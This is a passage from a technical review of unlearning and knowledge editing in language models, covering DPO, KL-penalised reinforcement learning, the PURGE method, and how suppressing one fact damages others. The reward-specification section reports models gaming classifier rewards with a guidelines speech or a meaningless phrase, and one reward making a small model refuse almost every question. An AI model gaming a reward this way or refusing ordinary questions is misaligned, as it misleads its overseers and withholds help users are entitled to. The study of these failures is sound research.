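where σ is a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two terms matters. If the refusal becomes half as likely and "Paris" a hundred times less likely, the loss improves although both answers have become rarer. This happens often in practice. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews several analyses in which DPO lowered the likelihood of the preferred answer as well as the rejected one.

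When both answers lose probability, it tends to go to whatever was already most likely. In principle, a matched pair should prevent this. If "Lyon" and "Paris" are single tokens after the same question and training pushes them equally hard in opposite directions, only those two logits change. But longer answers differ after the first few words, so the later updates apply to different contexts and don't cancel. Ren tested this with a toy model with a 16-token vocabulary. Training on random sequences as positive examples flattened its probabilities, while adding an equal number of negative examples made them more concentrated.

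*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the problem to "easy negatives", which are rejected answers that the model already considers unlikely. DPO shrinks its updates as the gap between the two answers widens, but the study finds that this often isn't enough. Once the model has stopped answering "Paris", a fixed dataset that still uses it as the rejected answer would consist almost entirely of easy negatives. A developer can limit this by stopping training early or by regularly replacing the rejected answers with ones the current model gives.

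### Reinforcement learning with a penalty on disclosure

Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model itself has just produced. A typical objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

The second term penalizes KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probability distribution is from the original's. If training fully optimized this objective, each answer's probability would be proportional to p₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β), where r(a) is its reward. With a reward of 0 for Paris and 1 for everything else, the other answers would keep their original proportions, so a small β would leave Lyon at 0.67, Marseille at 0.23 and Versailles at 0.10. A larger β would leave more of the target fact in place. At β = 0.5, Paris would stay at 0.24.

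Unlike the simpler penalties, the KL penalty therefore specifies how to share out the lost probability, but only for the questions on which training computes it. The reward alone has the same weakness as gradient ascent, since its average effect on the logits is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by p. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argue that squeezing also occurs in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They found that a model's chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts did not rise steadily with training, and they attribute this to probability collecting on a few dominant answers. This evidence is indirect, since other causes could also reduce the variety of answers.

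Zaradoukas and colleagues apply Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, to unlearning. Their method, PURGE, makes a model forget a famous person, such as Stephen King, in these steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts names and terms that describe the person, and the researchers keep the best 50 as a forbidden list.
2. The model answers each training question several times, which produces a group of different answers.
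3. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it contains nothing on the forbidden list and 0 if it does.
4. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
5. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each update by "clipping" and adds a KL penalty.

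Suppose six of eight answers to the question about France mention Paris. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two answers that avoid Paris each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. If all eight mention Paris, every advantage is zero and there is no training signal. If only one does, its advantage is −2.65, so GRPO strongly penalises a rare disclosure when one is sampled. But disclosures are sampled less often as training succeeds. One with a probability of 0.03 appears in only about one in five groups of eight. On average, the penalty still fades as the probability of disclosure, p, falls. Its multiplier is √(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.18 at p = 0.03.

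Zaradoukas and colleagues prove two bounds for this method. The first concerns leakage, the probability that the model produces something forbidden. After T updates,

leakage ≤ (1 − ηε)^T × original leakage

where η is the step size and ε is the clipping threshold. Leakage should therefore shrink towards zero. The proof assumes that each update reduces the probability of every forbidden answer by at least the factor 1 − ηε, and it attributes this to the zero reward and to clipping. But clipping limits how large an update can be and doesn't guarantee a minimum size, and a group in which every answer leaks produces no useful update at all. The guaranteed decline is also tiny. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a clipping threshold of 0.2, the bound falls by only 0.03% in 150 steps. A second version of the bound allows for some of the original model's behaviour persisting, and in the long run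 it guarantees only that the trained model leaks no more than the original.

The other bound concerns retained utility, meaning average performance on the questions the model should still answer, scored from 0 to 1:

change in average utility ≤ √(KL / 2)

Zaradoukas and colleagues measured a KL divergence of about 0.05, which gives a maximum loss of about 0.16. This standard bound requires the KL divergence on the retained questions, but training computes its KL penalty on questions about the target. A model could stay close to the original when asked about Stephen King and differ greatly from it when asked about other novelists. In the published algorithm, the KL penalty also compares the model with a reference copy, which is replaced by the current model in each outer round of training, so small drifts can add up. Even a valid bound would limit only the average loss. If questions about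 European capitals made up less than 16% of the retained set, the model could get all of them wrong without exceeding the bound.

### Which behaviour each reward selects

PURGE's reward treats a refusal, a change of subject and the false answer "Lyon" as equally good, since none contains a forbidden term. GRPO can therefore reinforce any of them, depending on what the model happens to try. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, tested how much the reward affects this choice. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to forget ten famous people, one at a time, using GRPO and LoRA with four different rewards:

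- The lexical reward is 1 if an answer contains no forbidden term and 0 otherwise.
- The anti-refusal reward is 0 if a forbidden term appears. Otherwise it is 0.4 + 0.6N, where N is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is not a refusal.
- The rubric reward gives 0 to refusals and has another language model grade the remaining answers. An answer that reveals facts about the person gets 0, one that is uninformative gets 0.4, and a useful answer about the broader topic gets 1, with other values in between.
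- The refusal reward is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is a refusal.

Before GRPO, the researchers briefly trained each model on example answers that discussed a neighbouring topic. They then asked 60 new questions about each person, and a separate language model labelled the answers. The table gives median results for the smallest and largest models. An answer could receive more than one label, and "refuses or avoids" includes changing the subject.

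| Reward | Parameters | Useful broader answer | Reveals target facts | Refuses or avoids |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lexical | 0.5 billion | 5.8% | 2.5% | 98.3% |
| Lexical | 7 billion | 95.8% | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| Anti-refusal | 0.5 billion | 90.8% | 57.5% | 20.0% |
| Anti-refusal | 7 billion | 97.5% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Rubric | 0.5 billion | 98.3% | 0.8% | 70.8% |
| Rubric | 7 billion | 98.3% | 1.7% | 77.5% |
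| Refusal | 0.5 billion | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Refusal | 7 billion | 9.2% | 6.7% | 95.0% |

The same lexical reward made the smallest model refuse almost everything, while the largest kept answering but revealed target facts in half its answers, presumably in words that weren't on the list. Only the rubric reward consistently produced useful answers with little leakage. A standard unlearning benchmark did not distinguish these outcomes. For the 3-billion-parameter models, all four rewards lowered the benchmark's score for remembering the target. The lexical reward lowered it by 0.32 and the refusal reward by 0.26.

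Training also produced responses that satisfied the reward without showing the intended behavior. One model trained with the anti-refusal reward answered a question about Karl Marx with a long statement about its guidelines, which the classifier did not count as a refusal. Another model, trained to refuse, answered a question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative", which the classifier counted as a refusal.

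None of the rubric's criteria covers accuracy. Balbastre and colleagues show an answer about martial arts that earned full marks although it was generic and contained questionable details. A model trained with this rubric to avoid naming the capital of France could learn to give fluent but inaccurate answers about European geography. A developer who uses such a reward should have the grader also check accuracy.

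Without the initial training on broader answers, the rubric reward produced any learning for only five of the ten people in the smallest model, and for none in the largest. The larger models nearly always gave answers about the target, so their groups of sampled answers seldom contained an alternative to reward. Sampling 32 answers per group instead of 8 did not solve this in trials of the lexical reward. For a fact as familiar as the capital of France, a developer would probably have to teach the model an acceptable alternative first, so the choice of that alternative would be part of the training signal.

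### Whether reinforcement learning disturbs less

Many researchers expect reinforcement learning to disturb a model's other knowledge less than supervised training does, because the model learns from its own current answers (that is, training is on-policy). Supervised training usually uses answers from people or other models, which may differ greatly from what the trained model would say.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide some of the best evidence for this view. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. When supervised training reached similar levels of the new skill, the benchmark scores fell substantially.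 The GRPO training had no KL penalty, so such a penalty cannot explain the difference.

Shenfeld and colleagues then used the science questions to test whether GRPO differed from supervised training because it learns from the model's own answers or because it penalises wrong ones. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method that used both right and wrong answers from external sources behaved like supervised training. Learning from the model's own answers therefore seemed to matter more than penalising wrong ones. They used a preference loss for the external answers because lowering the likelihood of the wrong ones directly made training unstable.

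They attribute the result to how far training moves the model from its original behaviour on the new task, measured by KL divergence. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in language models. In the small network, supervised training on answers chosen to minimise the divergence did even better than reinforcement learning. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit from supervised training on acceptable answers sampled from the model itself.

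Later studies give less support to this explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO caused smaller losses on other tasks, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning retained more of its earlier skills despite its larger KL divergence. That study suggests that supervised training reorganises more of the network's internals, even when the outputs seem to have changed less.

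*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical argument using a toy model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. In this model, supervised training on new examples alone eventually drives the old behaviour's share to zero, whereas reinforcement learning with a KL penalty preserves it. However, the second result follows partly from assuming a training target that explicitly includes the old behaviour.

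The strongest contrary evidence comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They trained a vision-language model on five recent tasks in succession. Straight after learning each task, the model averaged 62.8% with supervised training and 59.3% with GRPO. By the end of the sequence, the averages on the same tasks had fallen to 40.3% and 48.5%. On eleven general benchmarks, the original model averaged 59.5%, compared with 44.9% after supervised training and 53.1% after GRPO. GRPO still caused less forgetting on average, but the losses were large, and on one benchmark of questions about everyday scenes it did worse than supervised training.

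A KL penalty did not reliably help in these experiments. Luo and colleagues explain that GRPO computes the penalty on the current task, but the model forgets earlier tasks. PURGE's utility bound has the same mismatch.

How much a model forgets in supervised training also depends heavily on the source of the answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model and Google's Gemma on answers from a larger Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model forgot much less than Gemma. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions outside its training, it even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning. A substitute answer or refusal in the model's own style may therefore do less damage than one copied from elsewhere.

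In all these comparisons, models learned new skills, and suppressing a well-known fact may do more damage. A new skill often has many acceptable answers, some of them close to what the model already says. If the original model answers "Paris" with probability p, a result proved by Shenfeld and colleagues implies that any model that never gives that answer has a KL divergence of at least −log(1 − p) from the original on that question. This minimum is 1.2 when p is 0.70 and 3.9 when p is 0.98. If KL divergence does predict forgetting, reinforcement learning will offer the least protection against it when training suppresses the facts a model knows best.

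The closest test on real facts, by Zaradoukas and colleagues, is inconclusive. PURGE, which uses reinforcement learning, lowered a 3.8-billion-parameter model's score on direct questions about the target from 0.523 to 0.422, and its score on neighbouring facts from 0.538 to 0.525. NPO lowered the same two scores to 0.257 and 0.457. PURGE did less damage to neighbouring facts, but the model also forgot much less of the target, so the comparison cannot show whether reinforcement learning or the weaker forgetting protected the neighbouring facts.

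## Predicting how far the damage spreads

Before training starts, a developer would like to know which other answers a penalty will damage, and how badly. A simple formula predicts the effect of one small training step. The effect of a full training run is harder to predict, but researchers have found several patterns that help.

### What one step does to another fact

After one small penalty step on "Paris", the change in "Madrid" depends on how far the gradients of the two answers, g(Paris) and g(Madrid), overlap. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, derive the same relationship for whole sets of examples. Gradient ascent on a forget set F moves the weights by η × g_F, where g_F is the gradient of the average loss on F. Over a short enough distance, the loss on any other set D changes almost in a straight line, so

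change in loss on D ≈ η × (g_F · g_D)

The step also damages D if the product is positive. Kim and colleagues use the formula to predict the direction of each change and which sets one step will damage most, not the outcome of a full run.

The formula does not depend on whether one fact implies another. A penalty can therefore damage an associated fact and leave an implied one untouched when only the associated fact has a gradient similar to the target's.

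The product can also be negative, which makes the other answer more likely. This happens to rival answers to the same question. In the earlier example with Paris at 0.70 and Lyon at 0.20, the formula predicts that one penalty step raises Lyon's log-probability by 0.36, while the exact increase is 0.34.

Dividing the change for Madrid by the change for Paris removes the step size:

change for Madrid / change for Paris ≈ cosine similarity × (length of g(Madrid) / length of g(Paris))

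Cosine similarity alone therefore predicts the relative damage only when the two gradients are equally long, and their lengths depend partly on the model's confidence. At the output logits, the gradient for a one-token answer has length

√[(1 − p)² + sum of the squared probabilities of all other answers]

This is 0.37 when Paris has a probability of 0.70 and the others have the probabilities in the earlier example. It is less than 0.03 for an answer with a probability of 0.98, so training at first has little effect on a fact to which the model assigns a very high probability, even if that fact's gradient points in the same direction as the target's.

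The length for Paris grows as training succeeds. After the five penalty steps that brought Paris down to 0.02, the length is 1.34, more than three times its starting value. Further gradient ascent therefore changes the shared weights more, even though there is almost nothing left to suppress. The fading penalties, such as NPO, counteract this.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues illustrates the danger of penalising answers that the model doesn't give. They chose 20 target authors from TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. For each target, the model had learned ten of the tested facts. In one run, gradient ascent penalised five of those ten. In another, it also penalised five facts per author that the model had never seen. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer before training and after 60 steps.

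| Facts tested | Before | Penalty on known facts | Penalty on known and unknown facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known facts under penalty | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Other known facts about the same authors | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

Adding the unknown facts barely improved forgetting but greatly increased the damage to everything else. The gradients of the unknown facts also overlapped far more with those of the retained facts. Kim and colleagues explain that the model has no specific memory of an unknown fact to weaken, so the penalty acts on general mechanisms instead. The same applies to a fact that training has already suppressed, which is another reason to stop early. A developer should also check that the model knows each statement in the forget set.

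### Overlap follows the wording

Sondej and Yang measured an 84% overlap between the updates for Paris and Madrid in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. The overlap measures how similar the updates are, not how much accuracy drops, and it varies across their other comparisons.

| Fact | Overlap with "The capital of France is Paris" |
|---|---:|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The Paris fact in German | 54% |
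| The Paris fact in Spanish | 48% |
| The Paris fact in Russian | 16% |
| The Paris fact in Portuguese | 4% |
| The fictional capitals Solitude and Edoras | 37% and 19% |
| Simple chemical facts, such as that salt contains sodium | 7–10% |
| The nationalities of Napoleon and Mozart | 4–12% |
| The library is quiet | −1% |

According to these figures, penalising the English sentence about Paris affects a different fact phrased the same way much more than it affects the same fact in Portuguese. A developer could therefore damage the model's knowledge of Madrid and still leave it able to name the French capital in Portuguese. The comparison covers only a handful of sentences, and a larger model might share more between languages.

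The way a network computes its updates explains much of this pattern. For a single token, the update to a weight matrix is the product of two lists: the activations entering that part of the network and the gradients coming back from the output. The overlap between two such updates is then

similarity of activations × similarity of gradients

Sondej and Yang found that activations were very similar across different facts, and gradients somewhat less so. When the model reaches "is", it has to produce the name of a capital whether the sentence is about France or Spain. If the activations had a similarity of 0.95 and the gradients 0.88, the product would be the observed 0.84. However, the penalty on Paris hardly affected false statements.

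The same problem appears with more specialised knowledge. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) identified the directions in which Llama-3.1-8B's activations varied most on a forget set of hazardous biology. The top 50 directions also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on ordinary biology text. Some corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks", or even to "the" and "in", while lower-ranked directions responded to details such as a particular virus strain.

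Common unlearning methods concentrated their changes in the top directions, as did fine-tuning intended to restore the hazardous knowledge. Sondej and colleagues conclude that this overlap makes unlearning damaging and easy to reverse. The overlap also motivates methods that project out the shared directions before each update.

### Why edits spread differently

Researchers first used gradient similarity to explain why edits fail to reach the facts they should change. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined GradSim as the cosine similarity between the gradient for the edited fact and the gradient for a related one. They edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 with ROME and MEMIT, two methods that calculate a direct change to the weights.

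If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, for example, the model should also infer that he speaks Arabic. On the RippleEdits tests, such changes succeeded more often when the gradients were similar, with a correlation of up to 0.85. Similarity also accounted for some illogical results:

- Asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the models still answered "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar.
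- Asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the models sometimes also answered "Syria". This wrong answer had a higher gradient similarity to the edit than "Arabic" did.
- In a bilingual model, edits made in Chinese or English often failed to carry over to the other language, and the similarity between the two versions was close to zero.

However, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation on the tests most relevant to collateral damage, which check facts that should have stayed the same. One possible reason is that the formula describes a gradient step, whereas ROME and MEMIT calculate their changes differently. The study also established only correlations, so similarity may not be what causes an edit to spread.

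ROME can damage facts about the edited subject more than facts that share only a relation with the edited one, the opposite of what Sondej and Yang's comparison suggests. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial facts linking 200 entities through 50 relations, then edited the facts one at a time. The models still correctly answered more than 99% of questions that shared only a relation with the edited fact, such as a question about Madrid as a capital after an edit to Paris as a capital. But they kept only 17 to 57% of their answers about the edited subject.

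Takahashi and colleagues traced this to the weight change, which had a stronger effect on inputs about the same subject. Using ROME to change the model's answer about the capital of France would therefore be more likely to damage its knowledge of the French currency than its knowledge of Madrid. In networks where a few entities had many connections, as in real data, editing a well-connected subject also caused wider damage. France is presumably such a subject.

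An output penalty works more like the gradient ascent in the TOFU experiment. Scores there fell to 0.624 on untouched facts about the target authors and to 0.658 on facts about other authors, so sharing a subject made little difference. The questions about other authors were worded much like the penalised ones. After training against the Paris fact, a developer should first check similarly worded questions, such as those about other capitals, and then other facts about France.

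### Damage to the arrangement of facts

Some groups of facts have a structure that a model represents internally. In Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, the representations of the twelve months form a ring. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens to such a structure when a method changes one fact in it.

They arranged 2,048 artificial entities in three unrelated circular orders and trained a two-layer model on relations such as "two places clockwise". The model learned the rings well enough to answer questions it hadn't seen in training. The researchers then used ROME to give one entity a new neighbour. They measured distortion as

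R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

where D is a table of the distances between the internal representations of every pair of entities, and the bars denote the overall size of a table. A value of zero means that all the distances stayed the same.

The next table shows the average effect on facts that the editing method was supposed to protect. Edit distance is the number of places between the old answer and the new one.

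| Edit distance | Change in accuracy | Distortion, R |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −1.9 points | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 points | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 points | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 points | 27.3 |

Nishi and colleagues found that moving an answer by one place did little harm, but moving it by two destroyed most of the model's knowledge. Even edits that corrected a mistake reduced accuracy by about 22 points on average. For these corrective edits, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.905). They call this breakdown "representation shattering".

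A milder version of the effect appeared in Llama 3 8B after 36 false edits about the order of the months. Larger errors distorted the ring more and gradually lowered the model's score on a general reasoning benchmark. This supports the explanation, but a single edit may do little damage even if 36 do more. The artificial task was also unusually fragile because every entity had a fixed place relative to all the others, while capital cities are less tightly connected.

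The result suggests that a developer who wants a replacement answer should choose one close to the original. Lyon, another large French city, may require less distortion than Nairobi. Only penalizing the original answer doesn't let the developer control what replaces it, although the squeezing effect would often make the replacement a plausible one.

### Whether shared structure causes the damage

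Entanglement is the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share internal structure. More entangled facts may be both easier to recall and easier to damage. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports this pattern in eight combinations of model and subject. Before unlearning, more entangled facts were easier to recall, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, they were slightly less likely to survive, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.25.

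The study attributes the reversal to repeated changes to the same weights as training proceeds through the forget set. But the correlations after unlearning are weak, and entangled facts may differ from others in several ways, such as how often they appear in the training data.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the idea more directly by building models with different amounts of entanglement. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved a small group of units in every layer for biology. During part of the training, they let biology articles update only these units and switched the units off for a tenth of the other articles.

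The six models used this procedure for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training. By three separate measures, longer use made the representations of biology more distinct from those of other subjects. The largest change came between 40 and 60%.

The researchers then used three methods to make each model forget biology. Weighted gradient ascent penalises biology text, especially tokens the model predicts confidently, while continuing to train on other text. RMU pushes the internal activations for biology text in random directions and keeps those for other text in place. Weight divergence regularisation trains on other text while moving the weights away from their original values. The table compares the least entangled models with the most entangled one after the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

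| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to nearby subjects, such as medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower | Slightly lower |

The differences for weight divergence regularisation were within the margin of error. RMU did so little damage to nearby subjects that a difference would have been hard to detect.

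This is the strongest evidence that entanglement causes some of the damage, because the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure could have changed other properties of the models. The experiment also separated a whole science from everything else, whereas reserving units for geography would not separate facts about Paris from facts about Madrid. A developer with a finished model also can't easily change how entangled it is.

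### How quickly the damage fades with distance

To find out how far damage reaches in larger models, Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics and created ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately, using two models and three algorithms. After each run, they tested the model on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic, and on passages about the other nine topics.

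They measured damage mainly by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text and is calculated as exp(average loss per token). To compare the damage elsewhere with the amount of forgetting, they defined a damage ratio:

damage ratio = log(perplexity after / before, other text) / log(perplexity after / before, forget set)

A ratio of 0 means the other text was unaffected, and a ratio of 1 means it was damaged as much as the target. The last column of this table shows the result of applying the formula to the average results for gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B.

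| Text | Perplexity after / before | Rise in loss per token | Damage ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 1.65 | 1 |
| Same topic | 3.80 | 1.34 | 0.81 |
| Other topics | 2.42 | 0.88 | 0.54 |

Damage to passages on the same topic was about four-fifths as large as damage to the target, and damage to passages on other topics was more than half as large. These are ratios of averages, so the average of the individual runs' ratios could differ somewhat. On Qwen2.5-7B, gradient ascent did even more damage, multiplying perplexity on the forget set by 12.85.

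The other two algorithms were NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model towards an adjusted version of its own output probabilities. Both had much smaller effects, multiplying perplexity on the forget set by only 1.05 to 1.65 and changing the other passages less. Part of this difference reflects weaker forgetting. But with every model and algorithm, the damage was greatest on average for the forget set and least for distant topics.

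Perplexity also overstates how much usable knowledge the model lost. Su and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and tested the Llama models on them before and after gradient ascent.

| Questions about | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forget set | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 points |
| Same topic | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 points |
| Other topics | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 points |

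By this measure, the damage to other passages was 39% and 31% of the damage to the target, much less than the perplexity ratios suggest. However, the model could still answer most of the questions about the forget set that it could answer before. A developer who kept training until the model failed those questions would probably do more damage elsewhere. These runs trained on 50 full passages for five rounds, so penalising one short sentence could have a very different effect.

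### Forecasting the damage before training

The amount of damage varied considerably between forget sets, even with the same model, algorithm and settings. Some topics caused wider damage when removed, and some were more easily damaged when other topics were removed. Su and colleagues therefore tried to predict the damage ratio from the texts alone.

They took 80 measurements of each pair of forget and test sets, including length, variety of vocabulary and distance in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. They fitted three standard statistical models to these measurements, without gradients or results from the new unlearning run. The distance between the centres of the two sets was the most informative measurement, with less damage when the centres were farther apart.

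The next table shows how much of the variation in the damage ratio the best statistical model explained (R², where 1 is perfect). "Cross-validation" means leaving out each of nine topics in turn, and "new topic" is a tenth topic that the researchers held back for a final test.

| Algorithm | Llama, cross-validation | Llama, new topic | Qwen, cross-validation | Qwen, new topic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
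| Gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| NPO | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

These figures are somewhat inflated because each comes from whichever of the three statistical models did best in that case. Su and colleagues report correlations as high as 0.93 for ranking the pairs by risk. But in a separate comparison on Llama, the full set of measurements reached only 0.54 to 0.59, so it is uncertain how reliable the ranking is. The distance between centres alone reached 0.35 to 0.60 in that comparison.

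A forecast like this could help a developer choose between forget sets or decide which topics need protection. It would be less useful for choosing between individual facts, since the study used whole passages. For a single fact, a developer could compute its gradient overlaps with a few hundred other facts on the original model. This takes much less computation than a full set of training runs, but it reliably predicts only the effect of the first training step.

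### Gaps that standard benchmarks miss

Average scores can hide severe damage to a model's answers on particular questions. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They tested four unlearning methods on two models with about 7 billion parameters. Three of the methods removed answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons, and the fourth, RMU, removed knowledge of hazardous biology.

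The researchers first wrote harmless questions using keywords from the forget set. If a text in that set mentioned mixing two chemicals, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. They then used reinforcement learning to train another model to find more questions that the unlearned model answered badly. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows the share of answers that received the lowest grade, alongside accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

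| Method | Keyword questions | Questions found by search | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLMU | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| NPO with training on retained text | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% | 57.4% |

Before unlearning, none of the answers to the keyword questions received the lowest grade. NPO left the MMLU score unchanged but ruined almost a third of these answers. After RMU, the model couldn't give a coherent answer about how virology relates to medicine and other sciences.

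The search looked specifically for questions the model would fail, so the figures for those questions don't estimate how often it fails in normal use. The keyword questions are a more representative measure of damage near the target. Many of the worst answers were incomplete or unintelligible, so the training may have damaged the model's ability to write an answer as well as its knowledge of facts. MMLU can miss damage to writing because it only requires the model to choose one of the options.

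Ko and colleagues tried two methods of repairing the gaps by training the LLMU model to answer the failed questions again. Both eliminated the lowest grades on the keyword questions, but harmful answers returned in 10% of cases with one method and 90% with the other. New searches also found more gaps.

Repeating the unlearning with the failed questions in the retain set cut the share of keyword questions with the lowest grade from 38.5% to 8.1%, but the share rose to 65.2% in the next round and then fell to 27.6%. A fixed list of retained facts may therefore protect those facts while moving the damage to other facts.

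### When a new answer leaks into other questions

Training can also make a model give a learned answer to questions where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, call this priming. They wrote 1,320 short texts, many of them false or bizarre, and trained language models on one text at a time along with ordinary data. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, which were colours, places, jobs or foods.

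One text associated the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also began to describe sand, human skin and polluted water as vermilion. The researchers measured this as

priming = average of [probability of the keyword after training / probability before]

where the average covers unrelated questions on the same theme, such as colour. Priming was much weaker on questions about other themes. Three presentations of a text, 20 training steps apart, were enough to produce the overall pattern.

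The best predictor of spread was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in the new text before training. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 tended to spread, while more likely ones usually didn't. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models.

To test whether the surprise was responsible, Sun and colleagues rewrote 48 of the texts that spread most. The new versions introduced the strange idea gradually, which made the keyword more predictable. Median priming fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models, although all three still learned the original texts. The researchers could not explain the mechanism. In PaLM 2, priming increased along with memorisation of the text, but in Gemma and Llama it did not.

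The experiment added information to the models, so its results apply most directly to training with a replacement answer. A developer who teaches a model that Lyon is the capital of France should check whether "Lyon" starts appearing in answers about other countries' capitals or about where French institutions are based. The risk is probably greater when the model initially gives the replacement a very low probability. A bare penalty gives the model no new text to memorise, but it can still make one rival answer dominant through the squeezing effect, and nobody in these studies tested whether that answer spreads in the same way.

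## Testing facts that follow from the suppressed one

A test of facts that follow from the suppressed one needs an answer key that matches the developer's goal. The right answer to "Which river runs through the French capital?" depends on whether the developer wants the model to withhold the capital's name, forget it or replace it with another, while the right answer to a question about the capital of Spain stays the same. The test also has to separate old answers that survived training from new mistakes, because a simple score counts both as failures.

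### Building the questions

Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark in 2023 to find out what else changes when an editing method changes one fact. They wrote questions under six criteria, all about facts within two steps of the edited one. If an edit makes Lyon the capital of France, the criteria apply as follows:

- **Logical generalization** covers facts that follow from the edit by a rule about the relation itself. Paris, for example, is no longer the capital of France.
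- **Compositionality I** combines the edit with a fact about the new answer, such as which river runs through Lyon.
- **Compositionality II** reaches the edited fact through another subject, as in "What is the capital of the country where Victor Hugo was born?"
- **Subject aliasing** uses another name for the subject, such as "the French Republic".
- **Preservation** applies to relations with several correct answers. A country usually has only one capital, but a penalty on stating that France borders Spain should leave the model able to say that it borders Italy.
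- **Relation specificity** covers facts about the same subject that don't depend on the edit, such as the French currency.

For a penalty, the developer needs a different answer key for each goal.

| Question | Silence | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of which country is Paris the capital? | Declines | Doesn't know | None |
| Which river runs through the French capital? | The Seine | Doesn't know | The Rhône |
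| What is the capital of Victor Hugo's native country? | Declines | Doesn't know | Lyon |
| What is the capital of the French Republic? | Declines | Doesn't know | Lyon |
| What is the currency of France? | The euro | The euro | The euro |

To find the facts that depend on an edit, Cohen and colleagues listed by hand, for each of 54 relations, which other relations could change with it. Changing someone's mother, for instance, can also change their siblings and aunts. They kept a question only if the model already knew the facts needed to answer it, because a model that never knew which river runs through Lyon would fail anyway. They also kept an edit only if the model gave the new answer when asked directly. When a model is trained with a penalty instead of edited, the equivalent condition is that it has stopped answering "Paris" to the direct question.

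### Most failures are new mistakes

The three weight-editing methods that Cohen and colleagues tested averaged only 38 to 66% accuracy across models. Results were usually good for subject aliasing and much worse for some other criteria. After editing with ROME, GPT-J answered 53.8% of the logical generalization questions correctly for randomly chosen facts but only 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. France is a popular subject, so its capital may be an especially hard case.

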